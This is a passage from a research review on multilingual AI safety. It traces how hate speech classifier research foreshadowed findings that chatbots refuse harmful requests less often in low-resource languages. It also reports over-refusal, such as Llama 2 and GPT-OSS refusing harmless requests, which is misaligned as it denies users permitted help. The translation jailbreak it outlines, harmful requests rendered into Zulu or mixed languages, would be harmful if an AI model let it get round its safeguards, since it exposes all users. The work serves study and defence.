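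The older work gives stronger evidence for the second claim, because transfer experiments could change the training language and keep the test posts the same. Researchers outside OpenAI could not do this with GPT-4, so the October teams had to infer the cause from the pattern across languages. That pattern has more than one possible explanation, because languages with little safety data also have little training data of other kinds.

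On the third claim, the attacks on classifiers closest to translation swapped single words between languages, so translating the entire message was new. It also takes less skill, because the attacker doesn't need to know which words matter. Later work has combined the two ideas. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites an experiment in which prompts that mixed languages got past GPT-4's safeguards up to 40% of the time.

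Deng and colleagues tested a remedy that resembles the earlier transfer experiments. They had ChatGPT write 50 English training examples, 15 about unsafe requests and 35 about ordinary ones, and translate them into nine languages. Fine-tuning on all 500 examples cut the average unsafe rate outside English from 10.2% to 4.0%. This result fits the 2022 finding by Röttger and colleagues that the first few dozen labelled posts in a language help a classifier most. There was also a familiar trade-off, as raising the share of safety examples made the model safer but worse on general tests of reasoning and language understanding.

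Wang and colleagues used a simpler remedy, telling ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language. This cut its rate of unsafe responses from 16.8% to 9.7% over three kinds of request in four languages. The rate fell from 13.0% to 2.7% in Russian, but only from 23.7% to 20.3% in Japanese. Stappen and colleagues had improved a classifier in much the same way in 2020 by translating Spanish tweets into English first.

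The fifth claim has no close equivalent in abuse detection, because a classifier that fails in Zulu does not generate text. Yong and colleagues found that many of GPT-4's answers were coherent and on topic once translated back, which suggests that researchers had underestimated its ability in low-resource languages. The answers were less detailed than those an English jailbreak produced, so the 53% success rate in Zulu does not mean that they were as useful.

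The sixth claim follows from the fifth. Google Translate already covered 77 low-resource languages, so an English speaker could exploit the weakness without knowing any of them.

According to Yong and colleagues, unequal treatment of languages used to cause mainly problems of "utility and accessibility" for speakers of low-resource languages, but now it endangers all users. Their description of the earlier period leaves out content moderation. Burmese and Amharic speakers had faced a safety problem for years because Facebook could not reliably detect incitement in their languages. The change was that people outside those communities were now exposed as well.

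### Opposite errors

Classifiers often erred by flagging harmless text, while chatbots often erred by refusing too little. Nozza's transferred classifier flagged harmless Italian swearing, and ChatGPT, when Das and colleagues used it as a classifier, misjudged most of the harmless Hindi statements. GPT-4 refused slightly less often in Hindi than in English, and much less often in Zulu, whereas a chatbot with the classifiers' tendency would have refused too much in Hindi.

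The contrast is not complete. Some classifiers missed hate, particularly in unfamiliar scripts, and the October papers did not report refusal rates for harmless requests, so they could not have detected excessive refusals. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) later tested five leading models of that year with 100 harmful and 100 harmless but sensitive requests in the 24 official languages of the European Union. It found no link between a language's resources and how often the models refused the harmless requests.

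This difference in direction affects whether the October 2023 results count as a rediscovery. The argument that they do starts from the close resemblance between safety training and zero-shot transfer. Abuse detection researchers had shown that what a model learns about harm in English transfers poorly to other languages, and worse to some than to others, that changing the form of a text can defeat the model, and that a small amount of local data helps. OpenAI had said in March 2023 that it had not robustly tested its safeguards outside English. Someone who knew all this could have predicted that GPT-4 would be less safe in Bengali than in Italian.

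The same person would have had trouble predicting the rest. The classifier results gave no reason to expect that harmful requests would get through more often, and one of the closest precedents, ChatGPT's over-flagging in Hindi, suggested they would get through less often. The classifier results also did not show whether GPT-4 could write a usable answer in Zulu, and if it could not, weak refusals would have been nearly harmless. The size of the effect did not follow from earlier work either. Macro-F1 scores typically fell by 0.1 to 0.3 in transfer, while GPT-4's rate of engaging with harmful requests rose from 1% in English to 53% in Zulu.

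The first argument is more convincing about the pattern across languages, and the second about the type and size of the failure. Neither establishes whether the two weaknesses have the same cause. Researchers could examine that question only later, with models whose internals they could inspect.

### Do the two gaps share a cause?

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) reported the first detailed test in *The Language Barrier*. They found the same pattern in GPT-4 as the October teams had. Between 25% and 38% of its relevant answers were harmful in nine low-resource languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Maori, compared with 0% to 2% in nine high-resource languages. They then tested Llama 2, a small Meta model with public weights, so that they could compare it before and after safety training.

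Each cell below gives the figure for high-resource languages first and for low-resource languages second. The harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers.

| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful, as a share of relevant answers | Relevant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% / 80.4% | 33.0% / 24.8% |
| After training on translated examples of good answers | 57.4% / 70.6% | 37.8% / 28.2% |
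| After further reinforcement learning | 66.0% / 78.0% | 33.8% / 23.6% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% / 57.0% | 90.8% / 36.8% |

Before safety training, the rate of harmful responses hardly differed between high-resource and low-resource languages. The gap appeared because safety training worked better in high-resource languages. This supports the comparison with transfer experiments, in which performance also drops when a model applies what it learned in one language to another.

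The second and third rows count against the simplest version of the shared-cause claim, that the models just lack safety examples in other languages. Shen and colleagues supplied the same translated examples in every language, and the gap still appeared. Their reward model, trained on translated rankings for reinforcement learning, picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% in low-resource ones, no better than chance. They concluded that the bottleneck lies in pretraining, so a model pretrained on little Igbo text cannot learn much from safety examples in Igbo.

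That conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence. A translation model produced all the training examples, so poor translations could also explain the weak results in low-resource languages. When they tried a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, the harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups of languages, so the 13.2-point gap between them did not change.

The choice of measure matters even more. Multiplying the two averages in the last row suggests that about 21% of all the chat version's answers in low-resource languages were harmful, compared with 32% in high-resource ones. By the unsafe rate used in the October papers, this model would have looked safer in low-resource languages. Its refusals were weaker in those languages, but only 37% of its answers were relevant, which limited the harm they could do. The same calculation for GPT-4 still shows much more harm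 in low-resource languages, at roughly 22% of answers compared with 1% in high-resource ones.

Whether target-language data fails, as reported, also depends on the model. ChatGPT, which already handled Bengali and Swahili fairly well, improved a lot with 50 examples per language. Llama 2 had little ability in Igbo or Kamba. In older research, a few dozen labels similarly helped classifiers a great deal in Italian but left them unreliable in Zulu.

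In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tried to separate the effect of English data from that of other languages. They started with two Llama models that other people had modified to remove the ability to refuse. They retrained one copy of each on English refusals only and another on refusals in 12 European languages. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer in the six less-resourced languages.

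| Model | Refusals stripped | English only | All 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.7% | 9.1% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English alone is not enough. Their results support this for the larger model, but the smaller one did better with English alone, even though the 12-language set had 12 times as many examples. The stripped models may also have kept some of their original safety training in other languages, which the English examples could have revived. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a model that was never trained on refusals in Latvian.

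### Recognising harm and acting on it

A chatbot that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it but not refused. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, a study of three open models with seven to nine billion parameters in 23 languages.

The researchers averaged a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a prompt, over harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages. They did the same for harmless prompts and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction along which any new prompt can be scored for harmfulness. Removing this direction from the activations reduced refusals of harmful prompts to almost zero in one model and below 15% in the other two, so the models' refusals evidently depend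 on it.

In low-resource languages, harmful prompts still mostly scored higher than harmless ones, but they scored lower than in English, and many fell below the cut-off at which the model refuses. This resembles a hate speech classifier whose cut-off suits English posts but is too high for Swahili ones. Aziz and colleagues reset the cut-off using only 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, without retraining the model. This widened the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

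Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, argue that the test was too easy because its harmless prompts looked nothing like the harmful ones, so a score could separate them by style or topic. They repeated the test with XSTest, a collection that includes harmless requests worded like dangerous ones. A question about killing a frozen computer program is this sort of request. HateCheck uses the same principle.

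A simple classifier was trained on one model's activations for English prompts and then applied to nine other languages. The numbers below are the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Similar harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
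| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic the classifier could barely tell the two apart. A second model gave almost the same results. On this evidence, the model is worse at recognizing harm in low-resource languages, at least when the harm depends on what a request means and not just on its subject.

The main doubt about this finding is the translation. A small translation model produced all the prompts, and it could easily lose the one word that separates a harmless request from a harmful one. Balani and Panda checked its quality by translating the prompts back into English and comparing the letters with those of the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored equally well, yet only Telugu had a large drop. The check is reasonable for general quality, but a translation can match most of the letters and still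 miss that one word. The harmful prompts also differed between the two tests, so the harder harmless prompts are not the only cause of the drop.

Both explanations probably hold in part. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal in most of the language-model pairs it covers. Its interpretation is closer to Aziz and colleagues' view that models represent the concepts but do not connect them to refusal. An earlier claim that one refusal direction works in every language was based on 14 languages, but *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that only one of them, Yoruba, was truly low-resource.

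Tokenizers may contribute too. In one of the models that Balani and Panda tested, Telugu needed about eight word fragments for each English word, while Mandarin needed about one. Languages with more fragments tended to have larger drops. Hindi was an exception, with about as many fragments as Amharic but a much smaller drop. Nine languages are also too few to separate this effect from the effect of general resources. Still, the pattern is consistent with earlier reports from builders of moderation tools that common tokenizers split Quechua words in the wrong places.

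For low-resource languages, the claim that classifiers and chatbots fail for the same reason holds in a broad form. Both depend on what a model learned about a language in pretraining, and both learn about harm mainly from English. The claim holds less well for well-resourced languages. Nozza's classifier failed in Italian, a language the model knew, because of an idiom, while GPT-4 refused harmful requests in Italian as reliably as in English. GPT-4 was also a far larger model, and the October tests would not have caught the kind of false alarm that Nozza found.

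### The size of the gap in 2026

The gap is still large in small open models. The first three rows below come from Aziz and colleagues and the last two from Krasnodębska and colleagues, who tested both the ordinary and the stripped versions of the Llama models.

| Model | Measure | Better-resourced languages | Less-resourced languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | harmful requests refused | 85.6% | 28.8% |
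| Llama 3.1 8B | harmful requests refused | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | harmful requests refused | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | harmful answers | 2.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | harmful answers | 1.6% | 4.4% |

On average, the three models in the first study refused 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 44% in low-resource ones. They refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so their refusals there were not simply random.

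The second study covers only European languages, and its less-resourced group includes Polish, which the first study counts as high-resource. The smaller Llama gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests in Polish but to more than a third of them in Latvian. The larger Llama's figure for Latvian was 6%. The gap between languages seems to be smaller in larger models, though two models are limited evidence.

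A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request doesn't always give harmful help. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares four open models in English and Somali. For three of them, most of the Somali answers were off topic, incoherent or in another language. The difference in refusals between the two languages was real, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the models could do in Somali. Researchers had the same difficulty with GPT-4's Hmong answers in 2023.

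In 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues tested five larger models, and only GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 answered harmful requests significantly more often in languages with fewer resources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B showed no significant trend. The test included few truly low-resource languages, and translation errors affected the results. The team checked 19 accepted requests in Latvian and found that two had become harmless in translation.

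It is hard to tell from public figures how large the gap is in languages like Zulu for the strongest current models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.7% of harmful requests when used without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model), and to 99.5% on the company's website. Both figures pool seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. None of these is in the low-resource tier by share of Common Crawl, and the pooled figures could hide a difference between English and Hindi.

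A large government test suggests that some weakness remained in 2025. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and partners from other countries translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. They found that defences against jailbreaks were the weakest of the five areas they tested, especially outside English. Automatic judges disagreed noticeably with human experts, most of all in Japanese and Telugu, so tests that rely on them may overstate or understate the gap between English and other languages.

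In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents AI developers, summarised these results in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. The report says that developers rarely do safety training outside English, and then only in a handful of high-resource languages. It also says that nobody knows whether the failures come from the models, from the classifiers that companies place around them, or from both. If the failures come from the classifiers, the older research applies directly, because these classifiers do the same job as a hate speech detector. Lemofouet and colleagues describe one such classifier, built for Singapore with local categories of harm and code-mixed text. It outperformed commercial moderation tools, and its developers found that adding crudely translated training data made it worse.

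## What the 2023 papers and later reviews cited

Hate speech researchers had documented several of the patterns that the October 2023 papers reported, but this does not show whether the three teams knew that research. Their reference lists show which earlier work they chose to acknowledge. The lists compared here come from the papers' revised versions of January, March and June 2024, and they differ slightly from the originals. For example, Yong and colleagues later added the other two October papers to their list.

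| | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | January 2024 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
| Entries in the list | 56 | 39 | 45 |
| Main works on hate speech or toxicity | Jigsaw competition, CONAN, RealToxicityPrompts | ToxiGen, OpenAI's paper on detecting undesired content | ToxiGen, papers on making language models less toxic |
| Multilingual works among these | Jigsaw, CONAN | none | none |
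| Claim to be first | none | first multilingual jailbreak dataset | first multilingual safety benchmark for language models |

Two of the teams cited ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated English statements for hate speech detection. None of the teams cited Nozza's transfer experiments, Multilingual HateCheck or any study of how platforms moderate languages other than English.

Eight works appear in all three lists: OpenAI's GPT-4 report, Meta's report on Llama 2, four papers on safety training or red-teaming, and two tests of ChatGPT's general ability in many languages. The teams evidently started from the same recent research on chatbots.

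### How the teams used earlier research

The works Yong and colleagues cited came closest to the older field. They cited six works, including Jigsaw, CONAN and RealToxicityPrompts, to argue that researchers build toxicity and bias tests for high-resource languages. Bengali, which they classed as mid-resource, was an exception because it already had many abuse datasets.

The 2023 papers and later reviews did not mention that Jigsaw was a test of zero-shot transfer. They cited *No Language Left Behind* for the number of languages it covers, not for its work on toxic translations.

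To explain their results, they took the idea of mismatched generalization from a paper on jailbreaks, and their account of inequality between languages from general NLP studies such as that of Joshi and colleagues. They also listed earlier ways to disguise a request, including Morse code, Pig Latin and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. Leetspeak is much like the misspellings that Hosseini and colleagues had used against Perspective in 2017, but the team cited only jailbreak research for it.

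Wang and colleagues discuss related work in two parts, one on safety and one on language models' performance in many languages. They don't mention multilingual hate speech research in either part, though it would have fitted between the two. OpenAI's report may have been their starting point. They cite it for the claim that most safety research is in English, and their remark that there is "some evidence" of safety training carrying over to other languages repeats a phrase from OpenAI's footnote.

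Deng and colleagues mentioned ToxiGen and OpenAI's detection paper as examples of filters that screen a model's output. They did not discuss whether such filters work outside English, the question hate speech researchers had studied most.

### What a missing citation shows

Authors who don't cite a work acknowledge no debt to it, but they may still have known about it. Authors leave papers out to save space or because they consider the subject separate. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues cited the other two October papers, even in versions from five and eight months later, when they had very probably heard of those papers.

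Yong and colleagues cite Jigsaw and CONAN once, in a group of six references, so they may not have read either closely. But CONAN's full title describes it as a multilingual dataset for fighting online hate speech, so they at least knew that such research existed. The other two reference lists contain nothing comparable.

Some of the omissions have a practical reason. The teams needed requests for a chatbot to answer, but a hate speech dataset consists of posts to classify. Wang and colleagues searched NLP, security and AI only for existing tests of language model safety, so they would have missed most hate speech datasets.

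The design of the experiments is somewhat better evidence that the older work had little influence. None of the three papers reports how often, in each language, the chatbot refused harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A team that had built on HateCheck, which includes harmless statements that resemble hateful ones, would probably have tested this.

### Claims to be first

Yong and colleagues did not claim to be first. They called their work a preliminary exploration of an underexplored area.

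Deng and colleagues described their dataset as the first multilingual jailbreak dataset, "to the best of our knowledge". No hate speech dataset contradicts this claim, and NewsGuard's April 2023 test had only seven prompts. The closest earlier work is the test set of Wang and colleagues, posted earlier in the same month as Deng and colleagues' paper. It included instructions in ten languages designed to mislead a model. Elsewhere, Deng and colleagues make the narrower claim that theirs was the first "manually-created" dataset, which is easier to defend because Wang and colleagues began with machine translation.

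Wang and colleagues claimed to have built the first multilingual safety benchmark for language models, but whether it was the first depends on what counts as one. In 2021 Ousidhoum and colleagues measured insults and stereotypes in the output of English, French and Arabic models. HONEST, which Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy published the same year, tests how often language models complete a sentence with something hurtful. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) includes HONEST among the multilingual safety datasets it reviews. By that definition, HONEST preceded Wang and colleagues' benchmark by more than two years. Their claim is much stronger if it covers only tests of chatbots with safety training, since the models tested in 2021 were not trained to refuse anything.

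### A review based on the word "safety"

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much safety research covers languages other than English. Two of the three researchers who wrote the GPT-4 study also worked on it. The team searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional society for NLP, for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They read nearly 300 of these papers and discarded 28% as unrelated to language model safety. The first three columns of the table below show their counts.

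| Year | English only | Another language, or several | Difference | Share not English-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 23% |

Yong and colleagues conclude that the language gap is growing. The absolute difference between English-only papers and others did grow, from 5 to 83. They also write that the increase was "disproportionately concentrated" in English-only research, but their counts do not support this. Between 2020 and 2024, English-only papers increased about 20-fold and other papers 35-fold, though the latter started from a single paper. Between 2023 and 2024, both groups grew a little more than fourfold.

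The share of papers that were not English-only fluctuated from year to year and did not fall steadily. The early percentages mean little, because one more such paper in 2020 would have raised that year's share from 14% to 25%. The share was 19% for 2020 to 2022 combined and 23% for 2023 and 2024 combined.

English was still far ahead by every measure they used. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared in about a tenth as many papers. Most other languages appeared mainly in studies of many languages, which rarely examined any of them in depth. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied, while every paper that covered another language did. The team also looked at 24 leading language models whose developers had published reports. Twenty supported many languages, but the developers of only five reported safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

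The choice of search words shaped these results. Hate speech papers usually describe their subject as hateful, abusive or offensive language and need not use the word "safety". The Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, one of the ACL workshops, averaged about 23 papers a year. The review counts only 7 safety papers for 2020, 11 for 2021 and 13 for 2022 across all ACL venues, so it must have missed most of that workshop's papers. It did include a 2021 paper from the workshop, about offensive language in Nepali.

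Yong and colleagues considered the two words a good proxy for research on language model safety. That may be true for work on refusals and jailbreaks, but the words are a poor proxy for research on harmful language in general, even though "toxicity and bias" is one of the review's categories. Including hate speech research would probably have raised the share of non-English work. Yu and colleagues found that about 39% of abuse datasets were in languages other than English by March 2022, though datasets and papers are not directly comparable.

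The team knew about this research by 2025. They cite at least five works on hateful or abusive language, including Nozza's transfer paper and a survey of multilingual abuse detection, and thank Nozza for comments on a draft. But they cite Nozza's paper only in their limitations section, where they list hate speech detection among other important research directions. They don't mention the transfer experiments on classifiers when they ask why training against toxicity carries over between languages better than refusal training does.

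The review also cites Nigatu and Raji's study of harmful YouTube videos in low-resource languages as one of several sources for the claim that commercial language models behave less safely outside English. The study is about a video platform, so it does not support that claim. It would have supported a comparison between chatbots and platform moderation, but the review does not make one.

### Two reviews from 2026

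Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed 43 studies and noted that the 2025 review had relied on two keywords. Their search terms covered harm more broadly and included "toxicity detection" and "bias mitigation", but not "hate speech". Each paper also had to mention large language models or transformer models, the type of neural network behind both chatbots and encoders such as mBERT. They excluded papers from before 2020, which ruled out CONAN, HatEval and the 2019 tweet dataset by Ousidhoum and colleagues.

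Their main search, on Google Scholar, returned about 2,500 results. They stopped after ten pages because the last two contained nothing relevant, so they looked at only a small part of the results. They also drew on an earlier survey and a second search tool.

The review covers work from both fields, including all three October papers, HONEST and research on classifying toxic Ukrainian text, but it omits Nozza's transfer experiments and Multilingual HateCheck. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that safety researchers name and define categories of harm so inconsistently that their datasets are difficult to merge. Hate speech researchers had already had this problem with their own labels.

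Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, go furthest in treating hate speech datasets and chatbot tests as one subject. They scored 37 datasets and tests, 27 of them about safety, from 0 to 2 on each of nine qualities. These are some of their scores:

| Dataset | Type | Text originally in the language | Local categories of harm | Attention to false alarms | Total out of 18 |
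|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2019 | hate speech | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| HASOC, 2023–2024 | hate speech | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| AfriHate | hate speech | 2 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Deng and colleagues | jailbreaks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

On this scoring, the hate speech datasets are better grounded in the languages they cover. They contain posts that people wrote in those languages, while Deng and colleagues translated English requests. The jailbreak dataset's score of 1 for original text looks too high, since mainly translated data should score 0.

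The zeros for false alarms are questionable because a zero is meant to show that researchers neither measured nor discussed the problem, and the F1 scores used in hate speech research count false alarms. The scores given to the 37 works are also fairly subjective. When the second author independently rescored 12 of the works, the two authors gave exactly the same score only 51% of the time, so a difference of one point between totals means little.

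Mustafa and Wu also use a HASOC hate speech competition covering four languages to question the common assumption that chatbot safety results always get worse as a language's resources decrease. The best F1 score was 0.85 in Bodo, a low-resource language of India, and 0.81 in English. Annotators agreed more often about the Bodo posts, which were also easier to classify. The comparison is a useful warning about the effect of data quality, but it is not evidence that detection works better in Bodo.

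Mustafa and Wu published their review in the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* in September 2026. Unlike the October teams, they cite research on how platforms moderate content, including the argument that moderation should be judged as a whole system instead of one decision at a time.

Even this review has large gaps on both sides. Of the three October papers, it cites only the one by Deng and colleagues. From the older field, it omits Nozza's transfer paper and Multilingual HateCheck. Mustafa and Wu say only five of the safety benchmarks they reviewed systematically measure false alarms. Including Multilingual HateCheck, which came out in 2022, would have raised the count to six.

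## Researchers and methods that moved into language model safety

Researchers can carry methods into a new field even when its papers don't cite the old one. Several people who had built tests for hate speech classifiers were testing chatbots by August 2023, two months before the October papers. Tests for excessive refusals and filters for chatbot inputs and outputs now use closely related methods.

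### Eighteen authors, at least three moves

Starting from older papers and including every author is fairer than looking only at well-known careers, which would favour people who moved. Five such papers are the nine-language experiments by Aluru and colleagues, the transfer study by Nozza, Multilingual HateCheck by Röttger and colleagues, the test of ChatGPT by Das and colleagues, and *A New Generation of Perspective API* by Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), which describes Google's toxicity classifier. Together they have 18 different authors.

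At least three of the 18 researchers have published on the behaviour of generative models: Paul Röttger, Bertie Vidgen and Debora Nozza. The count does not cover the later work of the other 15, some of whom may well have moved into this area too, so the true share could be higher than one in six.

All three researchers worked on Multilingual HateCheck, which had five authors, so the confirmed cases come from one team. Nozza didn't exactly move from one field to the other, since HONEST, the test of hurtful sentence completions, came out in the same year as Nozza's transfer study.

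The total also depends on what counts as research on generative models. Mithun Das, Saurabh Kumar Pandey and Animesh Mukherjee tested ChatGPT, but only as a hate speech classifier. Including them would raise the minimum to six. Mukherjee had already worked on the same task with an earlier kind of model in the 2020 experiments.

The Perspective paper had seven authors, three from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the tool, and four from Google Research. Their classifier had a lot in common with a language model. They first trained it to fill in missing stretches of text in many languages, and then to score toxicity. It reads individual bytes instead of fragments from a fixed vocabulary, which helps with misspellings and mixed scripts. On Hindi written in Latin letters, its larger version scored 0.97 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.83 for an mBERT-style model pretrained on online comments.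 Researchers with this background would not have needed many new technical skills to work on chatbots.

### Individual paths

Röttger led the work on HateCheck and its multilingual version, then tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. In August 2023, Röttger and five colleagues released a test of whether chatbots refuse too much (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*). At least five of the six had already worked on tests for hateful text. Röttger and Vidgen had built HateCheck. Hannah Rose Kirk had led HatemojiCheck, which tests whether classifiers recognise hate expressed with emojis. Federico Bianchi and Dirk Hovy had worked on HONEST with Nozza.

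By November 2023, Vidgen had joined Patronus AI, a company that evaluates language models. Vidgen, Kirk, Röttger and others then published *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023), a set of 100 dangerous requests that almost any chatbot should refuse. Kirk later led PRISM, a 2024 dataset of input from 1,500 people for training and evaluating chatbots.

Maarten Sap, another of OpenAI's testers, had studied generated text since co-writing *RealToxicityPrompts* in 2020. Sap later extended this research beyond English with Samuel Gehman, who had led *RealToxicityPrompts*, and Thomas Hartvigsen, who had led ToxiGen. Their PolygloToxicityPrompts (2024) contains 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages. Sap and Hartvigsen also worked on PolyGuard (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a filter for chatbots. Its paper cites PolygloToxicityPrompts as evidence that multilingual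 models are more likely to produce harmful content when prompted in languages other than English.

Roya Pakzad, who tested GPT-4 in Farsi, came from digital rights work. Pakzad's organisation had protested against wrongful removals on Facebook and Twitter two years earlier. Yong and colleagues cited Hellina Nigatu's study of YouTube in their 2025 review of chatbot safety, but the citation does not show that Nigatu changed fields.

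There is less evidence about the October authors' earlier work. Wenxiang Jiao, who co-wrote *All Languages Matter* with six others, had tested ChatGPT as a translator earlier in 2023. This fits the October teams' reference lists, which all included tests of ChatGPT's general ability in many languages, but one earlier paper is weak evidence about a whole team's background.

After October, at least two of these authors, Yong and Bach, collaborated with people working on multilingual training data. They wrote the 2025 review with Beyza Ermis, Marzieh Fadaee and Julia Kreutzer, who had helped create a set of harmful prompts in eight languages at the AI company Cohere.

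### Contrasting cases and excessive refusals

HateCheck contrasts hateful statements with harmless ones that use similar words. XSTest applies the same approach to chatbot requests, and Röttger and colleagues credit HateCheck for the idea. They wrote 250 harmless questions of ten types, including ones that involve figures of speech, words with two meanings, and violent acts in video games. They turned these into 200 unsafe questions with small edits.

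For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) becomes one about killing a person. A chatbot that refuses both is probably reacting to the word "kill", and one that answers both has weak safeguards.

Röttger and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into full refusals, partial refusals and answers that complied. These are the results for the harmless questions:

| Model | Fully refused | Partly refused |
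|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 objected to a question about where to buy a can of coke. It also fully refused 24 of 25 questions that mentioned a safe context such as a game or a sport. Mistral 7B had the best figures in the table, but without a safety prompt it answered extremely dangerous requests. GPT-4 had the best balance, refusing all but one of the unsafe questions.

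Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. They had made nearly the same diagnosis of XLM-T in Multilingual HateCheck. An early version of their paper on the chatbot test, along with other criticism, led Meta's Llama 2 team to remove the original system prompt.

XSTest and SimpleSafetyTests are both entirely in English. Röttger and Vidgen had extended HateCheck to ten more languages in 2022, but a year later they returned to English to write tests for chatbots. Their use of contrasting test cases therefore moved into language model safety before their multilingual work did.

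Other researchers have been slow to fill this gap. OR-Bench expanded the idea to 80,000 harmless requests that sound toxic, but its software for detecting refusals worked only in English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added French and German keyword lists, and still describes excessive refusal in mid-resource European languages as underexplored. The triggers for false refusals can also differ between languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* reports that, in the tests of requests to rewrite hateful text, more than 25% of the Spanish texts that Gemma 2 9B wrongly refused contained swear words. Across the models tested, 4% to 8% of the wrongly refused French texts did.

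The most extensive multilingual version so far, from *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), covers 60 languages. A language model replaces the harmful words in an English request with labelled gaps, such as one for an illicit substance. It translates this template, then fills the gaps once with harmful details and once with harmless ones. Multilingual HateCheck also used templates, with gaps for slurs and group names. Templates have a further advantage here, because a safety-trained model may refuse to translate a complete harmful request but will usually translate one with the harmful words removed.

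The table shows results for some of the models they tested:

| Model | Harmful answers, original English requests | Harmful answers, translated requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS have about the same unsafe rate, but GPT-OSS refused nine times as many harmless requests. Olmo's perfect English score did not predict its failures in other languages, while Llama did worse in English than in other languages. These comparisons with English are inexact because the translated requests also contain new details.

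The refusal figures are probably too high. Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, compared with 91% of the harmful ones. Some of the requests labeled harmless seemed harmful to them, for example because the model had only softened the wording or made the target fictional. If 35% of the labels are doubtful, all of GPT-OSS's refusals, which covered 31.8% of the requests, could in the extreme case be reasonable. However, it refused 45.1% of a second set of requests, so at least ten percentage points would be excessive even if the same share of those labels were doubtful. Since every model received the same requests, the ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages.

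### From toxicity classifiers to chatbot filters

A chatbot filter has to recognise many more kinds of harm than a moderation classifier does. Filters screen requests and answers, and they can also score safety tests when there are too many answers for people to read.

Vidgen and colleagues compared five filters for detecting unsafe chatbot answers. They first sent their 100 requests to 15 chatbots, with and without a system prompt that emphasised safety. Three trained annotators labelled all 3,000 answers and found 608 unsafe. Perspective matched the human labels 72% of the time, and GPT-4 with a suitable prompt matched them 89% of the time.

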